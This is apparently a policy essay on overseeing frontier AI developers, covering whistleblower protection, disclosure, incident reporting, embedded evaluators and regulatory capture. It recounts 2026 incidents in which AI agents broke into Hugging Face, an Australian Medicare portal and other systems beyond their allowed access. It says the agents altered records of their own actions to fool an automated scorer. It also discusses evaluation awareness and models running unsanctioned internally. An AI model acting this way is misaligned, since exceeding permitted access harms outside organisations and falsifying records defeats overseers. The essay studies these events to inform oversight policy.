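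The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, a breach of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, and could report it to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General, law enforcement or Congress.

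A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker had caused the delay in bad faith. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration.

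Asterisk supports the 180-day rule because it stops a hostile administration from leaving a complaint undecided forever. The department could still issue a hasty decision against the worker on day 179, but it would then have to defend its position in public. Six months may also be a long wait for someone without a salary.

The bill has stronger prospects than most AI legislation, but it has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley also tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

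Supporters of the bill have pointed out weaknesses in its wording. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that a worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had failed to respond appropriately, so an employer could point to almost any response as a defence. The bill also covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, which contains the main safety duties for frontier developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to Trahan's office, the House package from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If this also preempted those states' whistleblower provisions, staff would depend on whatever protection the federal text offered.

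More important for the press, the bill does not protect someone who goes to a journalist, so it would not have covered Kokotajlo's public warning. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or were clearly futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent, but not if the information was classified. They concede that protecting employees who go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, though other countries do so in some cases. Companies would reasonably worry about trade secrets, and a detailed public account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. For those reasons, official channels should come first, but they work poorly if the official in charge is ignoring the problem.

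### Contracts, shares and visas

A company can also silence people before they reach any of these channels. Under the bill, it could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected whistleblower, but it could still ask staff to sign one. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage people from speaking even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

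An SEC rule makes it a violation to impose an agreement that impedes someone from contacting the commission, even if no one stays silent as a result. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one company paid $18 million. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt a similar rule for AI. Such a rule needs an agency willing to enforce it, though, so it would be less useful under the kind of hostile administration that the 180-day route is meant to get around.

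Equity gives AI companies a stronger hold on their staff. Engineers at Anthropic report a median income of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. Staff at private companies can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so the company can influence their wealth long after they leave. Under the bill, a court would probably let a whistleblower recover vested shares, but the law on unvested shares is unsettled, and some judges consider their value too speculative. A worker who lost a $250,000 salary and $2 million in shares, then won the case after a year, would receive $500,000 in double back pay. If the court refused to count the shares, the worker would be $1.75 million worse off than if they had kept quiet. Sayidali and colleagues would add one sentence to the bill making it illegal retaliation to take back equity.

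Cash rewards might do more, judging by the health care frauds, but the bill contains none. The False Claims Act would help only if a developer had cheated the government, for example by lying about a model's safety to win a federal contract. Congress could offer whistleblowers a share of any fine for breaking an AI law, but today's fines are too small. At the False Claims Act's rates, a whistleblower would receive $150,000 to $300,000 from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Large rewards would also attract weak claims, although the 2007 version of the fraud study found that they had not led to more frivolous suits.

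Two groups would remain exposed even with better pay and contracts. Many researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. Outside evaluators often test models under unpaid partnerships, and the bill protects only people whom a company pays for work. It would not stop a developer from cutting off an evaluator who found something embarrassing. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a developer gives access under a written agreement, which would also make private auditing more credible.

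### Pressure on the press

Publishing a story has become riskier too. Asterisk reports that Trump and his allies have filed retaliatory lawsuits against the press and threatened to revoke the licences of critical broadcasters. This matters most for stories that embarrass both an AI company and the administration that favours it. Newspapers and websites need no federal licence, and The New York Times still published its investigation of Nvidia's customer Megaspeed. But a small outlet might drop a similar story because it could not afford to defend even a lawsuit it would win.

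The press has also shrunk. Most of the job losses in American newspaper newsrooms came after 2004, when the fraud sample ends, so the media's 13% may overstate what reporters could find today. Covering frontier AI takes fewer reporters than covering corporate fraud, because a few specialists can follow a handful of developers. But those specialists depend on the same companies for interviews, and Dyck and colleagues note that a journalist known for exposing scandals can lose access to information.

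Editors may also prefer a dramatic story, such as a resignation over the end of the world, to an important one, such as a missing risk assessment, even though readers can check only the second. But drama can also help. A scandal can push Congress to act on earlier allegations, even when those allegations were the better reason to act.

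## First dispute: what outsiders can see of frontier systems

A reporter can check whether a developer has published a risk assessment, but not what an unreleased model can do. Judges, insurers and state officials have much the same difficulty. Supporters of a dedicated regulator conclude that somebody needs a legal right to inspect the companies. Others think requiring developers to disclose more would be enough, because lawsuits and the press could then hold them accountable. The choice between these views depends largely on whether developers themselves know what outsiders want to find out.

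### Why frontier systems are hard to see

Outsiders see least of the models that a company uses only internally. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that its developer never meant to release, according to OpenAI (2026). No customer had used it, and no reviewer could have tried it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment. For example, a model with aims its developer did not intend might run without permission inside the company or interfere with its own successor. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. They also learned little about the company, such as whether it monitored every use of the model. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from earlier access,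 but the Hugging Face breach supports its argument.

Developers also keep secrets about the models they sell. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares AI with earlier technologies. A government laboratory can buy a car and crash it, and engineers outside the manufacturer know enough to predict much of the result. Inventors who wanted a patent had to publish how their inventions worked. Outsiders can send questions to a chatbot, but they can't see how often real users ask similar ones, and the company may have changed the model since they tested it. Some of this secrecy protects the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. An outsider usually can't tell which reason applies to a given omission.

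Testing is also expensive. University researchers can't afford to build their own frontier model to experiment on, and even reading an existing model's records takes great resources. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). CAISI's annual budget of $15 million would pay for less than 30 days of that search.

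A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", and behave differently. If it behaves well only for that reason, it will pass, and the tester will learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face case at OpenAI's request, found a related problem. The agents had altered records of their own earlier actions because they expected an automated scorer to treat those actions as cheating. Such records could mislead an auditor even if no one at the company had lied.

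Finally, the developer may not know what its model can do. Programmers can trace a failure in ordinary software to a particular line of code, but AI models come from a training process, and nobody can yet read them that way. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code. The model learned to write such code, but it also began advising users unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. Training methods that developers already understand can also produce unexpected abilities at a larger scale. Disclosure laws don't solve this problem, because companies can't disclose what they haven't found.

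### What each institution loses

A regulator that can't see the danger will probably set the wrong standard. An official writing rules in early July 2026 on how developers should isolate their models during tests might well have judged the existing precautions adequate. OpenAI's agents had already reached outside systems in May and June, but the public record contained no sign of it.

A plaintiff has to know that something happened and who caused it. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but for five days after announcing the attack it did not know whose agent it was, so it had nobody to sue. Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare health insurance system, did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if his company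 had not sent an email about it.

To set a premium, an insurer needs data on past losses, or at least a close look at the client. An insurer that priced OpenAI's cover in June 2026 would not have known about any of the incidents described in this section. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The insurer could have charged extra for the uncertainty, but it would have had no good way to decide how much.

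Companies do not have to answer reporters' questions. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it, saying the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). At that point neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's 37-page report, published in August, did not include the instructions the company had given the agents, and OpenAI did not reply when Forlini asked about them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

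### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team caught it, and the company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm went off inside OpenAI on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

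OpenAI's announcement credited its own security team with discovering the activity and Hugging Face's team with stopping it. It did not mention that OpenAI's alarm had come three days after Hugging Face went public, and OpenAI gave those dates only in August. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in July that OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The press publicised the delay before OpenAI published its own timeline, though it did not discover the breach.

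The Australian breach took much longer to emerge. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament at a senator's request. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the Hugging Face breach led it to review past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia uses for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient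 records.

Outside researchers found other incidents. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI's August report had described (The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found malicious activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software. OpenAI's staff realised that their own AI was responsible only after the group found the activity, according to two people familiar with the matter.

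Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have prompted it.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | How the public learned | Delay |
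|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | Anthropic's disclosure, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | From 13 May | OpenAI, for a stolen credential; an independent researcher, for the wider probing | OpenAI's August report, then Reuters | More than three months for the theft, about four or more for the rest |
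| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Prime minister's announcement, 24 September | 14 weeks |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July; OpenAI's admission, 21 July | Three days from the end of the attack, or eight for its cause |

No regulator, court or insurer made any of these discoveries. The quickest came from Hugging Face, a victim with a strong security team, and its announcement led OpenAI to search its own records. That is encouraging for people who rely on disclosure, since one company's decision to publish led to warnings for many others. But Hugging Face is an AI company that understands this kind of attack. Services Australia missed its breach despite having a round-the-clock security centre, and a hospital or small business would probably do no better.

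These incidents are weak evidence against regulators, because hardly any regulator had the power to find them. The United States has no dedicated AI regulator, and the EU's AI Office could not compel developers to hand over information until 2 August. The evidence also includes only incidents that came to light. In each, a model reached somebody else's computers and left traces there. If a model misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network, no outside victim or researcher would have anything to find.

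### What better visibility would be worth

Shavell's model gives a rough idea of how much visibility matters. In the invented example from earlier, half the companies could cause $20 billion of harm and the other half $200 billion. Each has assets of $400 billion, and there is a 50% chance that someone sues after an accident. The average cost to society per company is $3.15 billion under liability alone, $3.40 billion under a regulator that sets one standard for everyone, and $2.84 billion in the ideal case.

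Suppose a disclosure law made it easier to discover who caused an accident, raising the chance of a lawsuit from 50% to 90%. The safer company would now expect an accident to cost it 18 (all amounts are in billions), so it would spend ln 1.8, or 0.59, on care. The dangerous company would expect to lose 180 and spend ln 18, or 2.89. The remaining expected harm would be 1.11 for each company. Care and expected harm together would total 1.70 for the safer company and 4.00 for the dangerous one, an average of 2.85.

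A regulator would gain even more from better visibility. If it could tell how dangerous each company was, it could require 0.69 of care from one and 3.00 from the other, and reach the ideal of 2.84. Better visibility saves 0.55 under the regulator and 0.30 under liability. Choosing liability over the regulator saves 0.25 at first, but the two are almost equal once visibility improves. In this example, visibility therefore matters more than the choice of institution.

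That result depends partly on the companies' wealth. With assets of only $100 billion, the same disclosure law would cut the cost of liability to 3.06 and leave a clear gap between courts and a well-informed regulator, because evidence does not help a victim collect money that the company doesn't have.

The assumption that every developer knows how much harm it could do is more doubtful. Suppose the dangerous company wrongly believes it could cause only $20 billion of harm. Even with a 90% chance of a lawsuit, it spends only 0.59 on care, and society bears expected harm of 11.11. A regulator that relies on each company's own reports to set its requirement does little better, requiring only 0.69.

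| Arrangement | Developers know their own risk | The dangerous developer thinks it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, 90% chance of a lawsuit | 2.85 | 6.70 |
| Regulator sets each requirement from developers' reports | 2.84 | 6.19 |
| Regulator sets each requirement from accurate tests of its own | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Regulator sets one standard for everyone | 3.40 | 3.40 |

*Average cost to society per company, in billions of dollars, with assets of $400 billion. The figures leave out the cost of testing.*

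The crude single standard does better than either arrangement that relies on what developers know, because it does not depend on their judgment. It beats liability if dangerous companies misjudge themselves more than about one time in seven. Nobody knows how often real developers misjudge themselves. OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, and it took up to eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. Not knowing what a model did last month is different from misjudging what the next one could do, but a company with the first problem is likely to have the second.

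Where outsiders get their information matters. Disclosure gives them what developers know, which is enough when developers understand the risks of their systems. If a developer is wrong about those risks, only independent testing can correct it.

### Registering models

In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models. A developer that wanted to deploy a frontier model in the country would have to tell the government how much computing power and data it had used to train the model, where the data came from, which tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to pass any test. The government would penalize incomplete or fraudulent entries. It would keep the information confidential, as it does with tax returns, and the registry's staff would gradually learn enough to advise other agencies or form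 the core of a new one.

Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers in many countries have to check that new workers have permission to work. This would spread enforcement across thousands of customers and make it hard for a foreign developer to ignore the rules. It would also give the government an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not looked for, officials could suspend the registration of similar models, and customers would have to stop using them.

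The registry's weakness is internal deployment. A prototype that a company never meant to release would have no customers to check its registration, so suspending the registration would stop nobody from using it. Congress could require companies to register models when they start training them, but it would have to enforce the rule by inspection or fines. A registry also contains only what the developer knows. Hadfield claims only that it would lay the groundwork for later regulation, not that it would make frontier models safe.

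### Reporting incidents

Mandatory incident reporting would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the breach. For up to 54 of those days its security team had not recorded the incident, so no duty to report could have applied. If Australia had given companies 15 days to report, as California does for some incidents, OpenAI's email would have been due by 27 August once the team had recorded the incident, two weeks before it came. Even a report sent as soon as the incident was recorded would have arrived almost eight weeks after the breach.

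Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A legal deadline would probably help most with companies that are slower to report voluntarily.

Australia may soon provide a test. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the OpenAI breach. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider" it. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards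 and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time should receive some protection from penalties, and a new regulator would be able to evaluate models independently. The protection matters because companies have a reason to stop looking for incidents if they are punished for every one they find.

Someone also needs to receive the reports. OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox, and several agencies then took days to pass the news upwards. If one office received AI incident reports, a developer would know whom to call and officials could notice a pattern. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, but each site's owner would have seen only one odd event.

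### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI test models that developers choose to share with them, which can reveal a good deal about what a model can do. OpenAI's July statement cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved in the breach, were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI wrote that the breach implied these abilities apply in the real world.

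The institute's tests had therefore given a useful warning about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. But testing a model's abilities does not reveal what a company does with them, so a laboratory test of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have shown the institute how well OpenAI was isolating its own experiments. Developers have reasons to agree to the tests, including free expert advice, but these are weakest when a company expects bad results.

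### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to admit them, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Such a team can watch a model during training and internal use, question staff and check whether the company follows its own rules. That would cover most of what Apollo says a final test misses.

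How much evaluators can accomplish depends on their contracts. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, describes negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said the reported demand did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and choose what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

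Companies reasonably fear that an evaluator could take their ideas to a competitor. One proposed remedy was to bar a team embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But the team then couldn't check one company's model for a flaw it had just seen in another's, and being able to do so is one of the main advantages of a central body of experts. Government examiners could move between companies more easily if a statute made it a crime to leak what they saw.

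Evaluators may also learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but even if OpenAI is right, other staff may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

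OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily, so nobody can force it to do more.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, outsiders with good access corrected an important error in OpenAI's account of its own models within weeks. OpenAI first said that all the evidence suggested its models were trying to obtain the answers to a test. It then gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at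 events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the probing in May. An evaluator who can't choose the dates may miss an earlier warning, even after answering the assigned question well.

### Compulsory access

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would replace these agreements with legal duties. The duties would apply to any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year, and they would cover models that a company uses only internally. Government teams would test models, and a standing group of examiners would inspect each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. ARI wants both because a test can show that a model has become dangerous and the company has done nothing, while an inspection can show that the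 company never ran its tests.

Developers would also file confidential reports every three months on how much of their research AI systems do. These would include the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the results that people check. If that work changed significantly between reports, the developer would have four business days to report the change. ARI adapted the idea from the reports that public companies file with the SEC. ARI singles out automated research because human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, and because automated research could make new dangers appear faster than officials can update their rules.

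Penalties would apply to false statements but never to a truthful disclosure alone. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra inspection. The EU's AI Office already has some comparable powers.

If OpenAI needs thousands of chips to search its own records, a team of forty inspectors could not do it by hand. They could instead ask how the company would notice if an agent left its test environment, then stage a harmless drill to see whether an alarm went off. Forlini's account of OpenAI's report suggests that such a drill might have exposed the weakness in the company's monitoring before July. ARI accepts that the government may eventually be unable to examine every developer often enough, and would let licensed private verifiers take over some of the work. The government would still do some of the examinations in every field, partly to check the verifiers.

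### Whether anyone needs a right of entry

The case for relying on disclosure, courts and the press is stronger than it looked a year ago. Hugging Face published its announcement voluntarily. OpenAI's review, its warnings to more than 100 organisations and California's investigation all followed. An independent researcher and an AI safety group found things the developer had missed, and a senator's request exposed the delays inside the Australian government. A broad duty to report would add the cases companies now keep to themselves, and anyone with grounds to sue could then get the details through discovery.

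But somebody must first have grounds to sue. HeadTopics reports that the agent's access to the Medicare data broke no Australian law, and that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. With a reporting duty, the public would have learned of the breach, but a court would still have had nothing to decide. Congress or a state legislature could create new grounds for a claim, but a court would still have to wait for an actual or threatened injury.

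Disclosure works worst for failures that a developer hasn't noticed and that leave no trace outside the company. Those are also the failures that most worry people who expect companies to use AI to build more powerful AI. If a company refuses to cooperate, compulsory access is the only remedy here that can uncover them. This is a strong argument for giving somebody a right of entry, but a weaker one for a regulator that can also license or block models. ARI would let Congress divide the work among several federal bodies. Congress could, for example, give CAISI the right to inspect developers and leave penalties to the FTC, state attorneys general and the courts.

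A right of entry would do little for those other institutions if inspectors kept what they learned secret. Hadfield's registry and most of ARI's filings would be confidential. In the model, confidential reporting would improve the regulator's standards without raising the chance of a lawsuit. ARI would publish summaries of developers' safety and oversight work and an annual report on the whole industry. It would not let a passed inspection protect a company in court. But a reader of the summaries could not tell whether officials had seen a serious danger and ignored it. Governments also have reasons to withhold embarrassing information. The Australian government accepted every recommendation of its review of the Medicare breach but did not publish the findings.

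## Second dispute: which overseers can be captured

A right to enter and inspect a developer protects the public only if the inspector serves the public, since an inspector can keep quiet about what they find. Companies want lenient treatment, and capture happens when an overseer comes to serve them instead. The government of the day may want to use an overseer to help its friends, punish its critics or hide bad news, which is better called political control than capture. Some political control is legitimate, since voters elect a president partly to direct the agencies, but it becomes a problem when officials use a safety power for some other purpose.

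Guarding against capture by politicians can make capture by companies worse, and vice versa. Officials politicians can't control may hear from hardly anyone except the companies they oversee. If a president can overrule officials at any time, a company only has to persuade the president.

### How companies win over a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually want regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. The American airline regulator, for example, had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Companies win these favours because each has a lot at stake. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to each of five developers and costs 100 million users $50 each. The developers will pay for lobbyists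 and campaign donations, while few users will spend much time on the subject.

A captured AI regulator could therefore be too strict as well as too lenient, if its rules hurt start-ups more than established developers. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, when he said the company was using fear to win rules that would damage start-ups. The charge fits the current bills poorly, because their heaviest duties fall only on the richest developers. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried more about weak rules or none than about overly strict ones. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, as a way companies shape policy, though 17 opinions cannot show how often it works.

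Firms can also capture an overseer whose staff want to work for them. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, who had until then mostly policed themselves. The Substack newsletter againstr recommends the board as a model for AI oversight because it has a permanent mandate and is independent of the firms it inspects. But in 2015 one of its inspectors left for the accounting firm KPMG and took confidential inspection plans with him. Staff still at the board later leaked more, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm used the leaks to clean up its files before inspections, and the SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. An AI regulator would have the same problem on a larger scale, since its engineers could multiply their pay by moving to a developer.

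Companies can also bypass a regulator and try to influence the legislators above it. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

A regulator that depends on a company's information can be captured even if nobody takes a bribe or a job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and Boeing has run a large unit of these employees since 2009. Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

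Boeing installed software in the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. An international panel of regulators reported in autumn 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

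After an 18-month investigation, a House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about a company test pilot's slow response in a simulator and had not told the agency. The pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired, a delay he considered catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, which is capture in the ordinary sense.

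Opacity also contributed to the FAA's failure, since even a completely loyal official can be deceived. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Capture and opacity make each other worse, because an agency that hands its checking over to the company it regulates gradually loses the staff who would notice a lie.

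In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it and to review the safety of critical new features before handing over the work. Managers who interfere with those engineers can now face penalties. Boeing employees still do much of the certification, so againstr overstates the change when it says the reform took Boeing out of its governing role and left it an adviser. An expert panel set up by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through pay and layoff decisions.

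AI legislation could easily recreate this arrangement, because several of the bills rely on auditors whom developers pay. Unlike Boeing's engineers, the auditors would at least work for a separate organisation. But if CAISI's staff only read auditors' reports, after a few years they might be no better at spotting a bad one than the FAA was.

### Whether one agency is the easiest target

The FAA's oversight of Boeing looks like strong evidence that a single regulator is easy to capture. The agency was expert and well established, yet Boeing, the largest manufacturer it regulated, still got its way on important questions. The response to the second 737 MAX crash also supports having several overseers. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019 and European regulators followed the next day, while the FAA waited until 13 March. But before the crashes these foreign regulators had largely accepted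 the FAA's certificate, so having many regulators added little until they stopped trusting it.

Small, scattered overseers can be captured too, and fewer people notice. American states license dozens of occupations through boards that often consist mainly of people in the trade. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The FTC, a national agency, challenged the board, and the Supreme Court sided with the FTC in 2015. A state office for frontier AI would oversee companies with far more money than dentists have, and fewer reporters would watch it than would watch a national regulator.

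The number of overseers therefore seems to matter less than where they get their information, money and next jobs. Having several overseers helps if they get these from different places, because the company then has to win over each one separately.

Capture should also be harder in frontier AI than in the industries Stigler studied. His theory works best when the whole industry wants the same thing, but AI developers disagree about federal law, and each has reason to report a rival that is getting special treatment. Banks and other large customers want protection from AI-enabled attacks, and they can afford lobbyists too. The exception is any policy all the developers want, such as a federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

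### What the government did to Anthropic

In 2026 the US government's treatment of Anthropic showed what political control of an AI developer might look like. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which demanded "all lawful use" of its Claude models. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In March the government formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which barred defence contractors from using its products in Pentagon work.

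Anthropic sued under both statutes and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation, writing that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. That statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough, whatever the motive. It also found that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety had not caused the ban, because the Pentagon had kept working with the company during years of that advocacy. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

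The government has a reasonable argument that a military should be able to refuse a supplier that limits what the military can do. Cancelling the contract would have achieved that, but the order also told other companies what they could use in their work for the Pentagon, and it followed public attacks by the president. The punishment has not ruined Anthropic, whose reported valuation has since passed $900 billion, but a smaller developer in the same position might have dropped its restrictions. National Law Review warns that the ruling could apply to ordinary suppliers, such as a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay.

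The suspension of Fable 5 in June is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order of 12 June gave no details of the danger. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Because the bar covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials described the evidence only orally, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), and Anthropic said that competitors' models could find the same software flaws. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

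The order looked like more punishment because it came so soon after the Pentagon dispute, but the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks.

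A specialised agency required to explain its orders would have made it easier to tell whether this was a sincere emergency measure or a political one. The agency would also need to be able to tell the president whether a model was safe.

### The Super Intelligence Force

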